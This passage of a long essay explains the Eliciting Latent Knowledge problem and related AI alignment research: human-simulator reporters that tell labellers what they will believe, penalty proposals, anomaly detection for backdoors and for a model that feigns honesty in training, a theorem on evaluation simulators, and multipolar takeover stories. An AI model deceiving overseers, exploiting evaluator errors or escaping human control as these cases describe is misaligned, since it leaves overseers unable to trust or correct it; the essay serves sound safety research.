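| Easy videos, ten labels wrong | 990 of 1,000 match | 1,000 of 1,000 match |

The developers can't train on the hard videos because they don't know the right answers. Both reporters score perfectly on the easy ones, so the outcome depends on which reporter gradient descent finds more easily. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a hypothetical example in which a model answers yes to this question because it predicts that the questioner is most likely to believe that answer.

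The last row of the table is worse for the owner. Suppose a thief left a good replica in ten of the easy videos and fooled the labellers. The translator answers that the diamond is gone and loses ten points. The simulator predicts the labellers' mistake and loses none, so training favours it. Random labelling errors would do less harm, because the simulator couldn't predict them.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with such errors. Labellers can skip any video they aren't sure about, and an AI critic can point out ways they might be mistaken. Developers can also look for the few examples that most influence disputed answers, then recheck or discard them. How many errors they can tolerate depends on how strongly training favours the translator to begin with. Ten wrong labels won't matter if the translator has a head start equal to 15, but a single predictable error could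 decide the outcome if it has none. Christiano and colleagues therefore mostly assume perfect labels and look for a way to give the translator a head start.

### What a solution must do

The report's appendix states the problem more formally. It starts with a model *M* and a loss, a number that is lower when the model does its job better. The job might be predicting video or choosing actions. Training *M* to minimise the loss gives the unaligned benchmark. To solve ELK for this benchmark, someone has to supply a modified model *M*⁺ that has the same inputs and outputs but can also answer a question *Q* in ordinary language. They also have to supply a way of training it that takes a similar amount of computation. The trained model must meet three conditions:

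- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- Its loss is about the same as the benchmark's when nobody asks it anything.
- When someone asks *Q*, it doesn't give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer *A*′.

Most of the difficulty is in defining "knows", which the authors don't do. They instead list signs that together make a strong case that a model knew better. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a replica that has a slightly yellower glint. People don't notice the glint, but the predictor forecasts it correctly, and the reporter still says the original diamond is there.

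The model's "yes" counts as a failure because, as in the earlier case of the convincing fake, the question is clear, the answer is wrong, and the model understands the word "diamond". The model also answers correctly when people can see what happened, and something in its computation tracks whether there is a replica. Its forecast of a yellow glint is accurate because of that tracking, and would have been wrong if the original had stayed in place.

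Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge always requires all of these signs, and they accept that people may eventually argue about whether a model "really knew" an answer. But the proposals they consider fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew. They would regard reaching the disputed cases as significant progress.

### The builder and the breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests proposals in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible predictor and the people who label its videos. The builder then says which reporter the method should produce in this case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can still argue that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. If that argument succeeds, the breaker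 needs another case; otherwise, the builder needs another method. In the first round, the breaker used the human simulator to defeat the baseline method.

Under the worst-case standard, the breaker needs only one plausible case in which a method fails. Christiano and colleagues give a practical reason for being so strict. A method that works because AI systems can't outwit people may fail soon after the systems become able to, perhaps with little warning and little time to find a replacement.

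### Labels from people who know more

The baseline is vulnerable because the labellers know only what they can see in the video. If they knew more, their labels would contradict the answers of a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer.

One way to arrange this is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool a second person, the observer, who watches the video. The operator then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. The observer thinks of three others, checks them, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer.

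But the breaker can describe a reporter that applies human concepts more thoroughly than either person does. It checks all 100 flaws, finds that somebody exploited flaw 9, and gives the same answer as the operator. It still misses attacks that no human concept covers. For example, the strong system might use an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

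The builder might then give people better concepts by having AI assistants run experiments and explain what they find. The operator could use this knowledge to devise attacks and to label them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate or amplification can make these assistants honest.

The breaker replies that gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anybody can understand it. A more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If explaining the predictor's knowledge takes ten times as much computation as training the predictor, developers can't teach people all of it and stay competitive. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person they can train within that limit would pass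 every test and still miss attacks that rely on knowledge this person lacks.

Imitative generalization tries to avoid this drawback by searching directly for the picture of the world that helps people predict best. As in the earlier example of the atoms, that picture may contain nothing people recognise as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine aliens giving humanity the code that simulates our universe, along with a program that renders it as video. People might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the code themselves. But by watching themselves in the video, they could perhaps match parts of the code to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it.

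That thought is encouraging, but it isn't a method. The authors want to explain how people would recognise the right match for any Bayes net they might receive. Until someone can, the developers have an excellent predictor but no way to tell a good reporter from a bad one.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* advises entrants that better data probably can't solve the problem and that they will need to "open up the black box". In practice, this means adding to the training loss a penalty that depends on how the reporter works. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training selects the one with the lower penalty.

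The most obvious penalty is on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human picture of the world, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Developers could shorten the translator further by training a separate reporter for each question. But the translator gets longer as the predictor's picture of the world diverges from the human one, with no obvious limit.

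Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object. This is easy for a glider, which has five cells and moves diagonally. An object with a million cells might move just as simply. The simulator would then need only a short rule for it, but the translator would have to store the whole pattern.

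A penalty on computation might do better, because the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to do inference in the human net. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, a translator that reads even 0.1% of them has to read ten billion. The simulator's work depends on the size of the human net, which may be far smaller.

For this penalty to work, developers would need training questions that are very hard for the simulator but that the predictor has to solve anyway. Hard questions are easy to find, but many don't help because the predictor can't solve them either. For example, if the predictor can't read an encrypted message, neither reporter can say what is in it. The authors couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would give the translator a large enough advantage, and left the question to further research.

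Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on results the predictor reaches late in its calculation. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. A thief puts a false picture in front of the camera in minute 1 and takes the diamond in minute 5, and the picture tears in minute 60. The translator can report the theft once the predictor has reached minute 5, but the simulator needs the predictor's result for minute 60 to determine whether people will notice. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, stops it from reading only the inputs and repeating the whole calculation itself.

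Now suppose a better thief permanently takes over the camera in minute 1, and will take the diamond in minute 5 only if the theft is sure to go unnoticed. In minute 1 it isn't clear whether the thief will take the diamond, but it is clear that people will never see anything wrong. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. It can therefore answer "yes" in minute 1, while the translator has to wait until minute 5, so the penalty now favours the bad reporter.

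Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. The translator works with only one predictor, and rearranging that predictor's variables would turn the translator's answers into nonsense. The simulator reads only the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. Memorising this takes little space if the predictor applies a few simple laws to a huge number of atoms.

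The last penalty is for inconsistency. Two break-ins might be almost identical, except that one leaves a reflection showing that the picture is false. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and people who compare the answers may become suspicious. Developers could make such comparisons at random. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten videos out of 1,000, so a reporter couldn't prepare for each combination separately, and answering honestly might then take the least work.

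The breaker replies that the reporter could aim to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect there is always some way to do this, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. It might also take less work than translating a very complicated predictor. But they call this argument "very far from watertight", and it is noticeably weaker than their case against relying on better labels, because they cannot describe a specific bad reporter and show that it earns full marks, as they could against the baseline.

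### Predictors that learn or plan

In all these arguments, the predictor is a fixed Bayes net. A real predictor might be more elaborate. For example, it might train a small model of its own to forecast how a thief's drone will fly. That model would have latent knowledge too, and the reporter would have to train a second reporter inside itself to get at it. However carefully the developers train the outer reporter to be honest, it might still train the inner one to be a human simulator, because a human simulator also gives answers people like.

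A predictor might also use an internal model to plan how to reach a low loss. Christiano and colleagues have some ideas for both cases, such as training the system to point out the inner model so that people can apply ELK to it directly, but they say they have "very little idea" how hard this will be. They set learned optimisers aside because they expect any solution to build on one for the simple predictor, and because it is hard to say what an inner reporter should do before anyone knows how to train an outer one. This order of work is sensible, but a solution for the fixed Bayes net might solve only a small part of the problem.

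### Forecasts and prizes

The authors ended the report with some hope, despite the failures they had listed. They had first thought the core of the problem was to find any training loss that is lower for the translator than for the simulator. Several of their penalties now seemed to achieve this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed. Christiano's co-authors had different views, but he put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

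The prize contest in early 2022 followed the rules of the game. An entrant had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample on a published list. The Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for any proposal that forced it to find a new counterexample. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered, if the proposal was promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

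The predictor could be far larger than the human net yet have a shorter description. Some tampering could leave no trace that any later experiment would find, and its early steps might not look like the early steps of any tampering that people could detect.

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight of the 25 first-round entrants shared $70,000 for their proposals. No prize in the whole contest exceeded $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000 prize. Winning a smaller prize didn't mean that a proposal worked, since the rules also rewarded useful counterexamples and clarifications.

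### Is the diamond visible for the usual reason?

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center turned to an approach that doesn't need a translator, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would start with a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. They would look for an explanation, in terms of internal computation, of why the model predicts a diamond in these cases. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

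For example, the image of the diamond normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image still doesn't change, but now because the thief built something that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation fails even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy, because the original atoms didn't stay where they were.

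A function *f*(*x*) might measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will look safe in case *x*, with E[*f*] as its average over the trusted cases. For a new case *x*\*, researchers want to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that normally make *f* vary, and how much comes from something new. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because how unusual an input is doesn't determine whether it triggers an unusual mechanism.

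This requires less than the original problem. The owner would learn that something is different, but not whether the cause was a fake diamond or a hacked camera. A new plan can also avoid raising an alarm. If a complicated trap catches the thief in a way nobody has seen before, the diamond still appears on camera for the usual reason. But some harmless changes, such as a new camera that processes images differently, probably would raise an alarm, so the owner might have to reject some good plans.

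The method might also catch a model that predicts honestly during training only to survive, then later gives false predictions to help a rebellion. The model would use the same knowledge of the world in both cases, but its answers would vary for different reasons. As a simpler test, researchers can train a model to respond abnormally to a secret trigger, known as a backdoor, and check whether a method detects inputs that contain the trigger.

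The main obstacle is that nobody has a good enough definition of an explanation. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center was devoting about a third of its research to finding one, and another third to using such explanations to detect anomalies. Researchers would then still have to find the explanation for a particular model, and the post says there is "a good chance" that no method can do this.

In 2026 the organisation aims to produce the estimates of catastrophic behaviour that Winer describes, which still requires understanding a model from the inside. But even with an estimate of how often a model fails, the vault's owner wouldn't know whether the diamond is there on a given night.

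### A theorem about training on feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. It represents the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for the model's decisions and its reward. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, and the reward can't depend directly on such a variable.

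An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. Suppose a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time. When the referee repeats one of the linesman's mistakes, the referee is honest but not truthful. In suitable environments, the truthful and honest answers are the same for a model that is capable enough and has the information to identify the right answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones.

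Let *S* be the set of conditions the developers can train in. Compare a model whose goal is to give its best guess about the truth with one whose goal is to match the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in *S*, the same answers are best for both goals, so no score there can tell the two models apart. The models will give different answers under any other condition where the evaluator makes mistakes.

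Friedl and colleagues conclude that if a training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well in *S*, it may produce the one whose answers match the evaluator's. They call this model an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator needn't be human. In the video example, *S* contains the 1,000 easy videos, and the models give different answers about the 30 hidden thefts.

They also prove a stronger result for evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training, meaning that the model's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case, every model that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. The ten labels that a good replica got wrong are learnable mistakes. If labellers instead pressed the wrong button on a random 1% of videos, the most likely label for each video would still be the correct one, and an honest model could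 get the best expected score.

The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not that it will or how likely this is. The theorem also applies only to methods that don't favor one model over another when their answers are equally good. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues explored are meant to create such a preference, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. It supports their view that scoring answers isn't enough, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback.

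The theorem's main contribution is to make the assumptions explicit. The stronger result covers only settings where an answer affects nothing except the model's reward, whereas in the vault, answers also help determine which plan the system carries out. Both results assume that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, which removes the problem of matching the predictor's concepts to human ones. The human simulator is therefore possible even when no translation is needed. But a remedy that works under this assumption might still fail for a predictor that has nothing corresponding to "diamond". Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean then.

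## From hard-to-measure values to plain facts a model already knows

The 2019 story mixes goals that are only hard to measure, such as less crime, with goals that are also hard to define, such as a better life. People may disagree about whether someone's life is better even when they know everything that happened. The owner's question about the diamond, by contrast, has a definite answer, even if nothing in the predictor corresponds to "diamond". ELK addresses the difficulty of measuring and leaves the problem of definition for later.

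Christiano and colleagues say so openly. They think ELK may contain most of what makes alignment hard, but they list several problems that alignment theorists work on and that they aren't addressing:

- the complexity or incoherence of human values
- the incentives of powerful optimisers
- the meaning of "agency" and of "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction)
- milder forms of optimisation, and Goodharting
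- the design of a reasoner that is competent at philosophy
- counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if things had been different, and decision theory
- the definition of honesty, and what it means to understand what a model is doing

They expect some of these to come up again during work on ELK. But they think it is much harder to solve a problem, or even to say what a solution should do, before there is a concrete situation that needs one.

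The reporter's answer is itself a proxy that can be Goodharted, because the search for a plan exploits even the reporter's rare mistakes. But here people can say exactly what it would mean for the proxy to be wrong.

### Questions people already understand

Narrow elicitation means asking only questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. The model doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts. If something important happens that people have no way to ask about, the model can attribute it to chance.

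Christiano and colleagues use an example to show when an ordinary explanation is still acceptable and when it is false. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. "Chance" is still an acceptable explanation, because people never had a better one for such choices. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People would normally explain this by saying that he learned it at school and is answering honestly. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and is producing the answer, that explanation is plainly false.

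Asking about causes also helps when a category is vague. If an AI system builds something like a strawberry out of atoms, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but clearly nobody picked it from a plant. If a strawberry did come from a plant, people can ask where that plant came from, and continue back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

Some concepts are too poor even for this. If people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, the model should perhaps answer "miasma" when ten guests fall ill after a party, since the word refers to whatever usually causes such clusters. It shouldn't give that answer if somebody poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method over a question about miasma, because making the question precise is a philosophical problem.

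### Three conditions for a useful answer

A plain question helps only if the fact is determinate, some model represents it, and people can ask about it. A failing proxy can violate any one of these conditions while meeting the other two.

Some critics doubt that facts are as determinate as the diamond example suggests. Commenting on ARC's announcement of the report, Charlie Steiner argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world. He did not object to eliciting knowledge for judgements that people are basically competent to make. But he worried about assuming competence for every judgement of interest until something goes wrong, especially if an optimiser is searching for cases where the details of human thinking matter.

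Ramana Kumar asked how it could be unambiguous that the diamond is in the room if any observation might mislead people. ARC replied that whether a fact is unambiguous is separate from whether people can discover it. In a simple imaginary universe, one can specify exactly what it means for the diamond to stay in the room, and also set things up so that no action would let a person find out whether it did. As with "knows", ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity" and didn't think it needed one yet.

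A related objection is that people may reach different judgements depending on how and in what order they learn the facts. ARC considers this tolerable if the model's answer is one that people could defensibly reach. That seems fine for a diamond, but it is less reassuring when one of the defensible judgements would be catastrophic and a search is selecting for plans that lead people to it.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* goes further and argues that extending even a plain concept to unfamiliar cases depends on values. In its example, a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, and a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose one based on what they wanted the distinction for.

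*Implications* then considers a hypothetical method that produces a reporter from a limited set of easy cases. The reporter never says "yes" when the truth is "no", and it correctly says "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones. Developers can add the new cases to the training data and repeat the procedure. If they can always find another predictor that does useful computation, the process can stop only when the combined reporters answer every case correctly. The reporters would then be right even in cases where people would have to revise their concepts, although the original data contained no information about people's values. *Implications* treats this as a reason to think no such method exists, but acknowledges that it has no formal proof and hasn't shown that the process would ever reach the point where every answer is correct.

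Commenters replied that the reporter doesn't have to resolve every case. It can output "ambiguous", and the planner can choose a future in which the diamond is clearly safe. One commenter also pointed out that the argument starts with only unambiguous cases and later includes ambiguous ones, so the final reporter is impressive partly because the questions it is supposed to answer have changed. These replies are a good defence of narrow elicitation, but the reporter still has to detect when a concept no longer applies.

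The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a case where that is difficult. A surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs all work, but it can't digest any food on Earth, so it starves. Mirroring a diamond the same way would do its owner no harm. A dog owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would ask whether the dog is healthy and might get a "yes". There is a definite fact that would have changed the owner's decision, and a good model could represent it, but the owner doesn't know to ask about it. Asking "Will the dog be alive in a month?" would reveal the danger without requiring the owner to know any chemistry.

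The remaining condition, that some model represents the fact, can fail even for the diamond, as in Wentworth's example of the perfect false feed. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, Wentworth and Rob Miles, also describes a plan that permanently feeds every sensor a simulation of an undisturbed vault. A predictor that avoids unnecessary computation may then reuse its "diamond" variable for the simulated diamond. After a theft, even a perfect direct translator would read that variable and report that the diamond was still there.

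The owner can ask whether the plan tampers with the sensors. But suppose the plan instead builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the video will look normal but not what the second AI will do, much as an amateur can predict losing to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. The owner then has to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors. In both cases a plain question reveals the problem, but nobody has shown that people will always think of the next question they need.

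One commenter objected that a system can't betray anyone using facts it doesn't know. The reply was that the planner, which chooses the actions, may know things the predictor doesn't. They agreed that the examples are no longer convincing if the reporter can also read the planner's computation, which seems a sensible requirement.

### Leaving the hard questions to later people

Christiano and colleagues think there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can work out later what they want. The systems also don't need to answer borderline questions about whether people are alive, healthy or happy, because if any of these is in doubt, something has already gone wrong.

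In the simplest use of ELK, people train a system on how much they like its proposed actions. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback if the people know everything the model knows. If they don't, ELK supplies the missing facts. But facts alone aren't enough for people to judge an action's consequences over centuries. To decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, they might need concepts that nobody has yet.

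The report's appendix therefore defines the AI's goal through a chain of people, each of whom chooses the next. This approach is called indirect normativity, because the goal is whatever the people at the end of the chain conclude, and nobody has to write it down in advance. In a simplified world without chance, it works like this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions and the world that would follow from each. These worlds contain people to whom its user could hand over the decision, mostly versions of the user a day later.
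2. The user asks plain questions about these people. If the version behind a locked door has eaten and the version behind an unlocked door has missed a meal, the user may prefer the first. The favourite is called *H*₁.
3. *H*₁ chooses a favourite, *H*₂, from the same worlds. *H*₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
4. The AI repeats this many times, then takes the action it predicts the final delegate will like best.

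Each choice is local. The user looks at what happened to a person over 24 hours and doesn't try to calculate the long-run effects of trusting them. The user can also choose someone else, for instance when close to death or when another person seems wiser. The hope is that later delegates will understand enough to judge the distant future.

Small errors can add up. If each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in ten years is about 31%. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it. Everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and they rely on their future self to choose well in turn.

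The procedure depends on large assumptions. It has to be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while an AI gathers resources and keeps options open for them. People have to accept that AI systems will mostly wait for instructions and meanwhile provide what present-day morality considers the basics. The AI has to be able to reason at a basic level about what people want and will say, and the people have to be basically reasonable.

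The AI only needs to know that distant generations would rather be alive and have influence than not. It doesn't need to predict their opinions in any detail. An unaligned AI would face a similar task, since it would have to gather resources for future copies of itself, which would gather more for later copies. So Christiano and colleagues hope that an equally capable aligned AI could manage the long chain of delegates too. This is a plausible argument about power, but it doesn't show that the chain would lead to a good outcome. They acknowledge this, and add that people would face basically the same question without AI.

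A commenter on *How is ARC planning to use ELK* asked what happens to desires people have but wouldn't want to have, such as a wish to hurt others to get ahead. Later delegates might outgrow such a wish. But someone who still has it chooses the first delegate, and that delegate could prefer a successor who has it too.

All this also assumes a solution to ELK. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, and found none that reliably handled three realistic challenges.

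### Subtle manipulation

Someone who looks a day ahead can tell whether they will have eaten or been shot, but not whether a clever talker will have persuaded them in a way they wouldn't endorse. Narrow elicitation doesn't help, because it can't distinguish random events from a plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong, and a procedure that relies on the viewer's later judgement would count this as a success.

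The proposed remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements that the viewer would have considered equally harmless beforehand. All but one would leave the viewer thinking a world full of paperclips is terrible, and the remaining one would make the viewer love it. If the AI averages the viewer's ratings across all 1,000, the paperclip world gets a very low rating. This works even if nobody understands the manipulative advertisement or knows that it was manipulative.

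The average can also be wrong. Suppose people stay sane in the air they are used to but go mad in almost any other mixture, too slowly for an observer to notice. Averaging over possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions people reach after going mad. Christiano and colleagues would give more weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved. But they wouldn't simply favour whatever happens by default, since the default might include the marketer.

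The AI might manipulate future people itself, because making them satisfied could be easier than serving them well. To prevent this, people in one possible future would judge a different one, so the AI couldn't raise a future's rating by making the people in it easy to please. This seems to remove an obvious incentive to manipulate them, but the judges may have different preferences from the people whose future they are judging.

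To defend against an outside manipulator, the AI must consider what the manipulator could have done but didn't. Christiano and colleagues think this may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. Their argument that narrow elicitation is enough therefore relies on counterfactuals, which they had earlier set aside. They call the approach their "current best guess", and it is the least secure part of their case.

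### Four cases

The following cases, three of them adapted from the two stories, test how far plain questions go.

| Case | Plain question | Would a model know? | Would the answer change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked crime figures | Did anyone delete reports of theft? | Yes, if it planned the deletions | Yes, the council would stop rewarding the figure |
| Colluding auditors | Did customers pay the money in this report? | Very probably, if it arranged the collusion | Yes, investors would keep their money |
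| A comforted citizen | Can my pension fund pay what it owes? | Not necessarily | Yes, if somebody asks |
| A policy with a harm nobody can state | None about the harm itself | Perhaps, in terms people lack | Only if the harm has familiar effects |

In the crime case, a model may know that the record is false without knowing how many thefts took place. The recorded figure is 200 whether there are 1,000 thefts and 20% are recorded or 500 thefts and 40% are recorded. A model trained only to forecast that figure could do so perfectly without distinguishing the two cases. The council would still learn from the model's answer about deletions not to trust the figure, but it might need a survey to find out whether its patrols work.

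The auditing example is the one most like the SmartVault. To get a false report past inspection, a system has to track the difference between real and reported revenue. The main practical difficulty is that the factory's system may have this information, while the investor can question only a different system.

The citizen is worse off, because an adviser trained to make people feel reassured has to predict their feelings but may never work out whether the pension fund is solvent. ELK can't elicit what no model has computed. The citizen could instead ask, "Would you have told me this if the fund were bankrupt?" The adviser may well know the answer, since it chose the message for its effect. But the question is about a counterfactual, and a person who already feels reassured has little reason to ask it. If the comforting message was that the citizen's life is going well, there may be no definite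 fact to ask about.

For the last case, suppose schools replace most teachers with AI tutors. Exam results rise, but after thirty years adults lack some capacity that nobody today has a word for. Parents can ask whether graduates will have friends, hold down jobs and understand a contract. If the harm affects any of these, parents can detect it by asking a plain question, just as a plain question would have saved the dog. Otherwise, they have to leave the matter to people in the future who might have the missing concept. But a parent who uses plain questions to choose a delegate would probably pick the graduate with the better exam results. That graduate went to the new schools and may be the person least able to see what is missing.

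## From a whole society to one developer and one model

Even a definite answer to a plain question only helps someone who can act on it. In the vault example, one owner asks one model about one plan and can choose another plan if the answer is "no". In the two stories, many firms, states and AI systems act over years, and people who see the danger can't stop it alone.

This omission matters most if a society could lose control even though every model answers truthfully. Christiano's 2021 story is a poor test of that because its machines deceive people throughout. The story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is a better test. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it on 31 March 2021, a week before Christiano posted his own. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful actors.

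### The production web

In Critch's story, competing companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated firms trade with each other so quickly that they form a "production web", which needs nothing from firms outside it. People get plenty of cheap goods, but even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

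Critch retells the story, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever firm automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out the steps. In his example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member.

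Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure and find ways for firms and states to cooperate more. He considers both kinds of work valuable and arguably necessary.

### Machines or their interaction

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that the systems in these stories weren't aligned with their owners. Christiano agreed. He said an aligned firm would automate just as fully and produce just as efficiently, so it would have no reason to stop paying out the proceeds to its shareholders. If air and water ran short, an aligned chief executive would put as much effort into securing them as other machines put into building factories. It would also explain to the board where things were heading.

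Critch answered with a more detailed version. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop.

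Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If each decision preserves 99.99% of the match between a company and its owners' wishes, about 37% remains after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. Christiano thought a standard example of misalignment is a system that keeps people happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want.

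Part of this dispute is about the word "misaligned", which Critch was willing to apply to his firms. But the warning in his version matters for ELK whatever one calls the firms. The system has told the board the truth and the board has gone ahead, so an honest reporter would add little.

Christiano also doubted that firms gain much by ignoring human values. Suppose the rest of the economy saves 99% of its income and one group saves only 95%, so that its members can live well. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

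Critch replied that groups seeking influence would often invest in the power-maximising firms or copy them. He also thought that such firms would bargain successfully with each other, because production is a simpler goal to agree on than human values. Christiano asked, as a concrete case, why the American and Chinese widget industries would cooperate better than the two countries do, when a firm that gave its know-how to foreign rivals would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why firms would reach such deals more easily than governments would agree on safety.

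Critch and Christiano had a similar exchange under Christiano's story, where Critch asked whether the whole collection of machines was misaligned or each one separately. Christiano said each one was. In his view, each machine was trying to make things look good and succeeding, rather than trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others. He thought that getting AI systems to try to do what their users want would prevent the production web, though not every danger from AI.

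Rohin Shah thought that each story needed both failures, and that neither story would be very plausible if people largely fixed either failure. This seems right for the stories as written, but it leaves open what happens if the machines are honest and the pressure to compete remains.

### When the truth doesn't change the incentive

Suppose two companies run AI systems that might cause a disaster. A company earns 8 by running its system. Each running system adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 100. On average, a company's result is:

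| | Rival runs its system | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs its system | −2 | 3 |
| Company stops | −5 | 0 |

If both companies believe the systems are safe, they run them and expect to earn 8. An honest reporter would correct this belief. The companies would then know that both would be better off stopping, but each would still do better by running its system, whatever the other did. Knowing this would give them a reason to negotiate, but they would still have to reach an agreement. If each let the other question its system, honest answers could also help them check that both were keeping the agreement.

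If the disaster were worse and cost each company 200, a company's own system would add 10 to its expected loss, more than the company earns by running it. The company would then stop even if its rival carried on.

Carl Shulman made roughly this argument against Critch. If AI advisers don't lie to their users, he said, they will tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated competition is about to kill them and everyone else. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons. They are few enough that a bargain is feasible, and powerful enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller actors. Shulman thought that aligning AI systems reasonably well with their individual users would remove most of the risk.

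The number of actors matters a great deal. If 100 companies each add a tenth of a percentage point, the total risk is still 10%. But even if each company would lose 200 in the disaster, its own system adds only 0.2 to its expected loss, so all of them keep going. Shulman acknowledged that his argument could fail if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

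Critch was less confident that governments would hold back. In 2021, he estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Neither he nor Shulman had much evidence beyond comparisons with earlier rivalries, such as the one over nuclear weapons.

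### Facts that no single model holds

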